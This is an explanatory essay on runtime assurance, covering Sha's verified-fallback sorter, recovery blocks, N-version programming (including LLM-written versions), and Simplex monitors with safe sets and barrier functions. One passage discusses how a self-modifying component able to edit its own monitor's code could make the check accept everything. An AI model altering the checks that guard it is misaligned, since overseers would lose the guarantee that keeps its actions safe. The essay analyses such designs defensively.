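# Runtime assurance: pairing unverified improvements with a verified safety core

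## What is runtime assurance?

Runtime assurance is a method of keeping a system safe when the part that normally controls it has not been verified. A second, much smaller part checks what the unverified part does and overrides any action that would break a stated safety limit. Engineers then have to prove only the smaller part correct. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control, spacecraft and robot arms, where the method often goes by other names.

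The unverified part can be a program, a neural network or a person. In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that a collision-avoidance system, which the jets had carried for less than two years, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lui Sha gives a hospital example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A patient presses a button for more morphine after surgery, and the pump has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient.

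### The sorting example

Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explains the principle with a harmless task, sorting a list, and two programs that can do it. BubbleSort has been proven to sort correctly, but it is slow because it repeatedly passes through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. ComplexFastSort is fast, but nobody has managed to verify it. Sha separates the critical property, sorting correctly, from the desirable property, sorting quickly.

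The user can run ComplexFastSort safely with a few safeguards. Each program runs in its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, so that faults in one do not spread to the other. ComplexFastSort can access the list only through a small verified object that Sha calls "permute", which lets it rearrange items but not modify, add or delete them. When ComplexFastSort finishes, permute goes through the list once to check that it is in order. A timer sets a deadline based on how fast ComplexFastSort is supposed to be. If the program finishes in time and the list passes the check, the system returns that list. Otherwise, BubbleSort sorts the items.

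The final answer is correct whatever the fast program does. A correct output contains exactly the items of the input, with no item larger than the one after it. Ordering alone is not enough, because a program that replaced the list with a row of zeros would satisfy it. Permute guarantees that the items stay the same, since it only rearranges them, and the pass through the list checks their order. Any list that comes out by the fast route is therefore correct. If the fast program produces a wrong order, loops endlessly or crashes, BubbleSort does the sorting, and BubbleSort has been proved correct. It can start from either the original list or the one the fast program left, since both hold the same items. The argument doesn't depend on how ComplexFastSort works, and Sha points out that it would still hold if a human did the sorting.

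The arrangement is worthwhile because checking whether a list is sorted takes much less time than sorting it. The check runs in linear time, meaning that its running time grows in proportion to the length of the list. For a million items it needs just under a million comparisons, while BubbleSort may need hundreds of billions. The user also knows the worst-case running time in advance, which is the timer's limit plus the time for the check and one run of BubbleSort. A faster verified fallback would shorten it.

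In general terms, ComplexFastSort is the untrusted component. Permute and the timer form the monitor, which watches execution and determines whether a result may go through. BubbleSort is the fallback, the verified behaviour that takes over when the monitor doesn't let a result through. The monitor, the fallback and the switch between them make up the safety core.

The guarantee depends on more than the core. The virtual machines must keep the two programs apart, the clock must run, and the compiler and processor must carry out the verified code as written. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must be correct for a guarantee to hold, and engineers try to keep it small. Sha has proposed building the high-assurance part directly into a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it.

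### Invariants, verification and testing

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches. One invariant of Sha's sorter is that the list holds the same items as at the start, and permute preserves it because it offers no operation that could break it. Many proofs about programs use invariants. If a condition holds at the start and no step can break it, then it holds however long the program runs.

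Pearce (2017) verifies a bubble sort program in this way, written in the programming language Whiley. The program sets a flag to true at the start of each pass through the list and to false when it swaps two items. The invariant is that while the flag is true, the part of the list already covered is in order. If the flag is still true at the end of a pass, the whole list must be in order, and the program stops.

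Verification here means proving that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testing checks the program on only some inputs. A proof covers only what the specification covers, and Pearce warns that a verified sort can still run out of memory. Sha's system would need a separate argument that BubbleSort always has enough memory.

Testing has a different weakness in that it can miss errors for years. This happened with TimSort, which is more or less a real ComplexFastSort. It is the default sorting program in Java, Android and Python, and runs on billions of devices according to de Gouw and de Boer. Their group set out in 2013 to prove it correct but could not, because it contained an error. TimSort cuts the list into sorted stretches and merges them, and it relies on each stretch being longer than the next two combined. To save work, the program enforced this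 invariant only for the last three stretches, on the assumption that all the earlier ones would then satisfy it too. That assumption was wrong, and de Gouw and de Boer built a list whose stretches broke the invariant and made TimSort crash. The program dated from 2002, and a decade of heavy use had not revealed the error.

The repair was small: the code now checks the last four stretches instead of the last three. Verifying the repaired version took more than two million inference steps, thousands of them done by hand. Sha's premise that one might be able to verify the slow sort but not the fast one looks fair as a description of the effort involved, even though the fast one turned out to be verifiable. In Sha's arrangement, the original error would only have caused a delay. TimSort would have crashed in its own virtual machine, the timer would have run out, and BubbleSort would have sorted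 the list.

### Three ways to accept a change

If the makers of ComplexFastSort release a new version, the system's owner could insist on a proof before installing it. That gives the strongest assurance, but the work may have to be repeated for every release. Few teams would undertake a proof on the scale of TimSort's each time a programmer improved a loop.

Testing a new version is cheaper than verifying it, and most software is accepted on that basis, but testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that some industries demand. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, designers must show that the aircraft stays within strict safety constraints under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is far more than anyone could fly to test each release.

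The remaining option, runtime assurance, is to run the new version without proving it correct, but within limits that someone has proved. The safety argument for the sorter doesn't depend on how ComplexFastSort works internally, so it still holds when ComplexFastSort is replaced. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that engineers don't need to repeat the verification when the untrusted component changes, and that the verification gets no harder as the component grows more complex.

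*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes an early demonstration with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart has to keep upright. Developers loaded untested control programs while the system was balancing the rod. If the rod strayed outside a set range of angles and positions, a simple controller known to work took over. The demonstration was a prototype of the Simplex architecture, Sha's design for switching between an unverified controller and a verified one.

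Runtime assurance does not guarantee that a change is an improvement. If an update makes ComplexFastSort scramble every list, the system still returns correct answers, but each one takes as long as the failed attempt, the check and BubbleSort combined, which is slower than running BubbleSort alone. Someone still has to measure whether the update is worthwhile. Hobbs and colleagues state explicitly that runtime assurance adds to confidence in the untrusted component and does not replace it.

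The guarantee also covers only conditions that the monitor can observe and the designers anticipated. Crenshaw gives both limits as reasons why no such design is absolutely safe, and adds that the pendulum's safety system could not have kept the rod up if a sensor had been faulty.

Sorting is also an easy case because a single pass through the list shows whether the answer is correct. A command to an aircraft's elevator usually can't be checked that way. Sha therefore has the monitor check only whether a command is safe, so a clumsy or wasteful command can still pass. The monitor predicts the state the command would lead to and allows the command if the fallback could still keep the system within its limits from there. The states from which the fallback can do this form the safe set.

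### The Boeing 777

Sha gives the Boeing 777 airliner as a real example. According to Sha, its flight computers have two sets of control laws, which are the rules for turning the pilot's movements of the column and wheel into movements of the surfaces on the wings and tail. Boeing wrote the normal set specifically for the 777, and it is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary set is based on the laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years and which engineers understood well. To benefit from both, Sha writes, the aircraft should fly under its normal laws only where the secondary laws could keep it stable.

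That would be the same pattern as the sorter, but the aircraft seems to fit it more loosely than Sha suggests. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, describes the change from normal to secondary mode as a response to failed equipment. The computers switch when too much has failed to support the normal mode, for instance when they lose all airspeed and altitude data. Bartley does not describe any check of the normal laws' commands against the range that the secondary laws could handle, or trace the secondary laws to the 747. The three flight computers compare their results, which would catch a broken computer but probably not a mistake in the control laws, because all three calculate the same laws.

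The secondary laws also run on the same flight computers as the normal ones, each of which holds around 132,000 lines of code, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (1995). If all three computers fail, the aircraft drops to a direct mode, in which much simpler, mainly analog electronics pass the pilot's commands straight to the surfaces. A mechanical link to the tail trim and two wing panels backs up the direct mode. These layers bring the 777 closer to Sha's principle, because each depends on fewer working parts than the one before it. The pilot can also select the direct mode with a switch, and can override other protections: if the pilot rolls the aircraft too steeply, the wheel becomes heavy, but a hard enough push overcomes it. The F-16's system instead assumes that the pilot needs checking.

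An incident in 2005 shows how much such systems depend on the data they receive. On 1 August, a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up and rose to about 41,000 feet, while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. Its display warned that it was flying too fast and too slowly at the same time. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event* (2007) traces the upset to the unit that supplies motion data to the flight computers. One of the unit's accelerometers had failed in June 2001 and begun to give false high readings, so the software had excluded it. When another accelerometer failed four years later, a software error caused the unit to use the first one's readings again.

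Testing and certification had both missed the error, but a check at run time limited the damage. The flight computer compared the suspect readings with those of an independent backup unit, which made the first pitching movement less severe, according to the ATSB. Johnson and Holloway add in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that this safeguard had been judged unnecessary after analysis and testing. The check did not prevent the upset, and the pilot had to disconnect the autopilot and fly the aircraft by hand. A monitor that works from false readings cannot determine whether the system is safe, so the sensors belong in the trusted computing base too.

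Johnson and Holloway also found that, in an early version of the unit's software, other functions had masked the error. The makers then revised the program to make workshop repairs easier, and the revision exposed the error again. Among other things, they changed the code that guards against faulty sensors by detecting them and shutting them out.

In Sha's sorter, ComplexFastSort cannot alter the code that checks its output. Sha requires that faults in the complex component never corrupt the simple component or the software that switches between them, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. If ComplexFastSort could edit any file on the machine, including the code of permute, a one-line change could make the check accept every list. The existing proof would still be correct for the original code, but that code would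 no longer be running.

A self-modifying system, which changes its own code, tools, instructions or learned parameters while in use, can be in this position by design. How much of the guarantee still holds if the part that changes can also modify its guard?

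## Can a backup and an output check make up for unreliable software?

Sha's sorter always gives a correct answer because someone has proved BubbleSort correct. Earlier designs had no such proof. In the 1970s, computer scientists tried to get reliable results from several programs that might all contain mistakes. They either checked one program's output and kept another in reserve, or ran all the programs and took a vote. Both approaches reduce failures, but how much depends on how often the programs go wrong on the same input, which turned out to be far more often than many designers had assumed.

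### Recovery blocks

Horning, Lauer and colleagues (1974), in *A Program Structure for Error Detection and Recovery*, described the approach with a reserve program, which goes by the name of recovery block. The aim of Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978), a reprint of a 1975 paper, was to cope with design mistakes left in the software, and not merely with hardware that occasionally malfunctions. A recovery block has a primary program, one or more alternates that do the same job differently, and an acceptance test. It works as follows:

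1. The system saves its current state.
2. The primary runs.
3. The acceptance test examines the result. If the result passes, the system discards the saved state and carries on.
4. If the result fails the test, or the primary crashes, the system restores the saved state, runs an alternate and applies the same test.
5. If every alternate fails too, the block reports an error to whatever program called it.

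In a square-root routine, for example, the primary could use Newton's method, which is fast, and the alternate could use bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing the root. The test squares the answer and compares the result with the original number, allowing for rounding. This check is much easier than finding the root, but it is not quite complete, because it would accept −3 as the square root of 9.

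The system restores the saved state because the primary may have overwritten data before it failed. But restoring memory does not undo actions outside the computer, such as printing a cheque or opening a valve. *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks* (Shrivastava and Akinpelu, 1985) therefore recommends keeping input and output operations out of recovery blocks.

Recovery is also harder when several processes run at once and exchange messages. Suppose process A fails its test and returns to the state it saved at 10:05. It had sent process B a message at 10:07, so B has acted on a message that A's restored state has no record of sending. B must therefore return to the state it saved at 10:03. But B had sent A a message at 10:04, and A's 10:05 state already reflects it, so A has to go back further still. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa describe how this "domino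 effect" can push all the processes back to their beginnings. Randell's remedy was the "conversation", in which processes save their states on entering and exchange messages only with each other until all of them have passed their tests. If one fails, they all return to the states they saved on entering.

The acceptance test limits how reliable the scheme can be. If the primary gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 runs and the test misses one wrong answer in ten, the system delivers a wrong answer about once in 10,000 runs. Adding more alternates cannot improve on that, because an alternate runs only after the test has rejected an answer. Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, points out that each service also needs its own test. For many tasks, a complete test would amount to solving the problem again, and its writer could easily make the same mistake as the primary's writer.

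### Voting instead of testing

Avizienis worked on an alternative, N-version programming, that doesn't require anyone to define what a correct answer looks like. Several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority answer.

If three versions of a program each fail with probability p, and their failures are independent, then at least two fail on the same run with probability 3p² − 2p³. For versions that fail once in 1,000 runs, that is about three in a million, so a very reliable system could be built from much less reliable programs.

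By the mid-1980s, engineers were using a simpler form of this idea. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. Two programs can't produce a majority, so these systems only compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, the A310's system disconnected itself and the railway signals turned red. This works when there is a safe state to fall back to and the two programs rarely make the same mistake.

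### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who list these examples, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

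Each student's program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and we would expect about 126 if the programs failed independently. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

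The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a line, handled an angle of 0 degrees or an angle of 180 degrees but not both. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused either mistake, and all the common faults in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

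Voting still helped. According to figures that Knight and Leveson published later, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, and a group of three failed about 40 times, so voting made the system around 17 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed only about once in a million, an improvement by a factor of several hundred.

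Avizienis and his former students criticized the experiment for years, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* around 1990. One complaint was that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually and tested too little. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry check on top of the programmers' own testing, and that the programs failed far less often than those in an earlier UCLA study. They conceded that this comparison might be unfair, because the UCLA tests may have been deliberately difficult.

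Another complaint was that a newer UCLA study had found hardly any identical faults in its six versions. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had not published the data needed to test for this. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left little room for diversity.

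Mark Joseph, one of the critics, also objected to counting a failure whenever a majority of versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. When they differ, no wrong answer has a majority, and the voter can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard a program could be made perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. Their reply is a good one if the system has to keep working without help, but Joseph has a point where a disagreement can trigger a safe response, as on the Swedish railways.

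The best evidence in Knight and Leveson's favour is a NASA-led experiment with 20 versions from four universities. It used a development method close to UCLA's, one of their critics took part, and it also found that the versions did not fail independently. Some other method might still produce independent failures, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. Avizienis had predicted only a "low probability" of similar errors, which Knight and Leveson considered too vague to test.

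### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Let t(x) be the chance that a version fails on input x, if the version comes from a programmer picked at random. Pick two programmers. Because they work separately, both of their versions fail on x with probability t(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the system will meet gives the probability that both fail, E[t²], where E means the average. Independence would predict (E[t])². The two are related by the definition of variance:

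E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

The variance measures how much t(x) differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never come up. Independently developed versions therefore fail independently only in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, with t = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with t = 0.5. A single version fails with average probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.00599², or about 0.000036. The true probability is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.0025, which is about 70 times higher.

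In this example, a vote among three versions only cuts the failure rate from 0.60% to 0.50%. Adding more versions doesn't help, because the majority is still wrong half the time on the hard inputs. If t were 0.6 on those inputs, a vote among a very large number of versions would be wrong on nearly all of the hard inputs, and the system would fail more often than a single version.

Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder case, in which no input causes more than 10% of programmers' versions to fail. They needed 17 versions to get the failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula.

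The result assumes that both versions come from the same population of programmers. If they come from two populations, A and B, that find different inputs hard, the chance of a joint failure is the average of t_A(x) × t_B(x). This could be lower than independence predicts if the inputs that are hard for one group are easy for the other. Developers mix programming languages, tools or, more recently, language models in the hope of achieving this.

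### Programs written by language models

N-version programming used to be expensive because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the idea again.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students. Using five coding tools, 23 models each attempted the same anti-missile program in three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more of the 48 failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, they used the circle that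 passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several tools.

The figures suggest that voting got rid of the occasional bad program but did little about mistakes that programs shared. Ron and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about voting, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and almost any two partners would outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The groups that did fail averaged some 416 failures each, presumably because two of their members shared a mistake and outvoted the third.

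In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks, with 12 models attempting 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. That share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where a backup is most likely to be needed.

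Choosing the models carefully helps. The pair whose failures overlapped least captured 69% of the possible gain with five programs. But no combination did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 without voting. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models, and in their data the stronger models had less in common with the others, so newer models may do somewhat better. Contest problems are also unusually clear and self-contained, and they expect even less diversity with vaguer specifications.

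### Why later designs verify a simple fallback

Cost is another argument against relying on several versions. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lecture slides based on Sha's, assumes that the probability of a program running for time T without failing is e^(−kCT/E), where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent building it, and k is a constant. With a fixed budget, each of three versions gets a third of the effort. The slides conclude that one well-made program is better than several different versions.

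That conclusion is too general. By the same formula, if the well-made program has a 10% chance of failing, three cheaper ones with a vote have an 18% chance. But if it has a 1% chance, they have only a 0.26% chance, as long as they fail independently. So for fairly reliable software, the case against diversity depends on correlated failures, which the experiments give good reason to expect.

The formula better supports the slides' other proposal, a simple backup that meets only the safety requirements. Making a program ten times simpler improves its reliability as much as spending ten times the effort on it. If the program is simple enough, somebody may also be able to prove it correct, as with BubbleSort. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, t_B(x) is then zero for every input. The chance that both programs fail together is therefore also zero, however unreliable the other program is and however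 similar their authors' habits are, so there is no need to estimate a correlation between their failures.

The proof still shows only that the software meets its specification, which can be ambiguous or wrong. Ron and colleagues found that some agents had interpreted an ambiguous rule about angles differently from the reference program, and a proof based on the wrong interpretation would have confirmed the wrong answer.

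A verified fallback also doesn't help with errors that the acceptance test misses. Sha places his sorter in the recovery-block tradition, but its test catches every wrong answer. Such a complete test is often impossible for a controller's commands, so his monitor checks only whether a command is safe.

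## How does the Simplex architecture keep an unverified controller safe?

The Simplex architecture, which leaves an unverified controller in charge only while a verified fallback could still take over, came out of work at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Its designers were responding to companies' fear of upgrading their control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve a product's yield and quality. The software change was minor, but the technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had halted production and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded the company not to install the improvement.

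Many industrial and defence systems already ran copies of one program on several computers and used the majority output. Sha and colleagues point out that this makes upgrades harder. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new program has a bug, the whole system fails.

Sha and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that the programs produce the same output. Two programs can back each other up if both meet the same basic requirements. An airliner's oxygen masks are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin, but they keep the passengers alive. Similarly, a simple older controller can keep a machine safe if a sophisticated new one fails. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a plasma deposition system,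 which is standard equipment in chip manufacturing.

### Safe sets

The 1995 report measured safety by distance, such as the distance to the edge of a cliff. For anything that moves, distance alone is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

Control engineers therefore distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently meets the safety limits, including the state of a car that has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. A set is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set and follows that controller never leaves. The safe set is a part of the constraint set that is forward invariant under the fallback, so once the car is in it, the fallback can keep the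 car off the wall indefinitely.

The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some controller could keep the system safe, given the limits of its brakes and engines. A fallback's safe set can't be larger than the kernel and is often smaller. Suppose a car's brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, but the fallback brakes half as hard to be gentler on the passengers. From 20 m/s, the car could stop in 40 metres, but the fallback needs 80. At that speed and 60 metres from the wall, the car is inside the viability kernel but outside the fallback's safe set, so the monitor would already have intervened. A more capable fallback lets the unverified controller operate in more states before the monitor intervenes.

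### The switching rule

At each step, the monitor lets the proposed command through if it would lead to a state in the safe set. Otherwise the machine carries out the fallback's command.

A short induction shows that a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Suppose the system is in the safe set now. If the monitor allows the command, it has checked that the next state is also in the safe set. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback acts, and the next state is in the safe set because the set is forward invariant under the fallback. As with the sorter, the proof doesn't depend on how the unverified part works, but it assumes that the monitor's model predicts each step correctly.

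Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback is full braking. A vehicle that brakes at rate a from speed v stops in v²/2a metres, so the car needs 40 metres to stop. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses this standard formula for a small rover with the same kind of fallback.

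The monitor must also account for what happens before its next check. In the worst case, the controller accelerates as hard as it can for 0.1 seconds. The car then covers 2.015 metres, reaches 20.3 m/s, and needs another 41.209 metres to stop, for a total of 43.224 metres. If the wall is at least that far away, the monitor can allow another step whatever the controller does.

A monitor that checks the actual command can be less strict. At 42.5 metres it would block full acceleration but could let the car coast, because the car travels only 2 metres in 0.1 seconds at a steady 20 m/s, which leaves enough room to stop. If the monitor ran only every half second, the worst-case threshold would rise from 43.2 to 56.6 metres.

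The calculation is reliable only if its figures are accurate. On a wet road where the braking deceleration is 4 m/s² instead of 5, a car that accelerated at the 43.2-metre threshold would hit the wall at about 9 m/s, even though the monitor had followed its rule.

### Computing the safe set or simulating the fallback

The safe set for a car and a wall is a one-line formula, but for most machines engineers have to work it out, either before the machine runs or while it is running.

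An explicit monitor uses a safe set that engineers computed in advance, so the check at run time is very quick. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a pendulum on a rotating arm, where a small neural network kept the rod upright. They used an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, to approximate the set of states from which a simple fallback controller could recover. Its four dimensions are the angles and speeds of the rod and arm. The monitor measures how close the system is to the ellipsoid's edge with a single number, from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the edge, which takes less than half a millionth of a second to calculate. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod before control returned to the network.

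Nesti and colleagues also isolated the network from the equipment. The network runs under Linux in its own virtual machine and can reach the motor only through a second virtual machine that holds the safety core. If Linux does not respond in time, the monitor detects the delay and can switch to the fallback. The slowest complete exchange took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

The switching rule checks the state that the next command would produce, but Nesti and colleagues' monitor checks only the pendulum's present state, so it switches only after the pendulum has left the ellipsoid. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the omission never caused a failure in their experiments. That is probably good enough for a laboratory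 pendulum, but the evidence comes from testing, since the induction argument no longer applies.

Computing a safe set in advance is very difficult for machines with many moving parts, and the methods that work tend to exclude many safe states. An implicit monitor instead simulates the fallback, starting from the state that the proposed command would lead to, and checks that the system stays within its limits throughout. Because the simulation can't run forever, it has to end in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as a car at a standstill or an aircraft flying in a fixed circle.

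Hobbs and colleagues explain that the larger the known safe set at the end, the shorter the simulation needed to reach it. Implicit monitors also adapt more easily when the surroundings change, because engineers need only update the simulation. But small errors in the model grow as the simulation gets longer, and a simulation that samples the path at intervals could miss a brief violation between samples.

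### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex system carries out either the controller's command or the fallback's. A car built this way would drive normally until it suddenly braked at full force, and near the edge of the safe set it might switch repeatedly between driving normally and braking. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, active set invariance filtering, which changes the controller's command only as much as safety requires.

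The filter needs a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, h = 10d − v² works, where d is the distance to the wall, because the car can stop in time as long as v² is no more than 10d. At each moment the filter picks the command closest to the one the controller asked for, provided that it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This is the control barrier function condition. For a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under command u, textbooks write it as L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0, in which the first two terms together are simply dh/dt. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all, so the system never crosses.

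For the car, dh/dt = −2v(5 + u), where u is the acceleration. With the simple choice α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ h/(2v) − 5. At 20 m/s this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the wall | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 72 m | 3 m/s² (the car's maximum) |
| 60 m | 0 (steady speed) |
| 50 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter slows the car gradually, but it starts to intervene at 72 metres, whereas the Simplex monitor doesn't intervene until 43.2. A steeper α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With α(h) = 5h, the filter would first limit the car at 46.4 metres. The condition has to hold at every instant, so a computer that updates the command only ten times a second needs extra margin.

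The guarantee also requires that some available command always satisfies the condition. For the car, full braking does, because it keeps h constant. For a complicated machine, the main difficulty is finding a function h with this property, similar to the difficulty of finding the safe set for an explicit Simplex monitor. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both approaches on the same simple vehicle, the filters were slightly more cautious than the switches, but all the filters and switches kept the vehicle within a similar range of states.

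### Returning control and retraining

Early Simplex systems disabled a controller after its first unsafe command until someone re-enabled it by hand, according to Phan and colleagues. That makes sense for a faulty upgrade, but it wastes a neural network that is usually right. If the system instead returns control as soon as it is safe, the network may immediately repeat the mistake.

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design returns control to the network only when the monitor is unlikely to reject its commands again soon. The monitor either simulates the network for a number of steps to see whether it would trigger the fallback again, or waits until the system is well away from the switching boundary. The choice of when to return control affects performance but not safety, because the monitor still checks every command after the network resumes control.

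The design also retrains the network while the fallback controls the machine. The network keeps generating commands, which the machine does not execute, and a simulation predicts the result each would have had. The training algorithm then heavily penalises any command that the monitor would have blocked.

Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over on 456 of 10,000 trips, and the network received about 71,000 updates. They then tested the original and retrained networks without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of trips on which the network proposed an unsafe command from 100 to 8, and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Another three million steps of ordinary training achieved much less, probably because the updates during use concentrated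 on situations the rover met. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, which made the task easier than driving somewhere new.

In a simulated artificial pancreas, the fallback switches off the insulin pump, because insulin can't be removed once the patient has received it. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a badly trained network. It triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

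The penalties for refused commands seem essential. In another experiment with a pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks only on the safe commands that replaced their own unsafe ones. These networks later proposed an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that received the penalties never did.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tests a similar combination on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, and derives the switching rule from a function much like h above. The fallback took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, and retraining prevented the neural network from causing further violations.

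The rover is a self-modifying system in a limited sense, since its network changes during use. The safety proof still holds after all 71,000 updates because retraining changes only the network, not the monitor, the braking routine or the model of the rover.

### A fallback that nobody has verified

Someone still has to prove the fallback safe in all these designs, and for complicated machines that can be as hard as verifying the main controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, found a way to do without this proof. Their fallback can be any program, even an incorrect one, because the monitor checks each plan it produces. The procedure at each step is as follows:

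1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends with something the machine can do forever, such as standing still or flying in circles.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the whole plan is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one, and the machine carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or if the fallback or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the plan already in store.

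The machine must start with a safe plan. After that, the monitor replaces each plan only with another safe one, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow, no matter how badly both programs malfunction.

This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan, but the machine would then never do anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller keeps full control when each of its commands leaves at least one safe plan available, the fallback always finds such a plan, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

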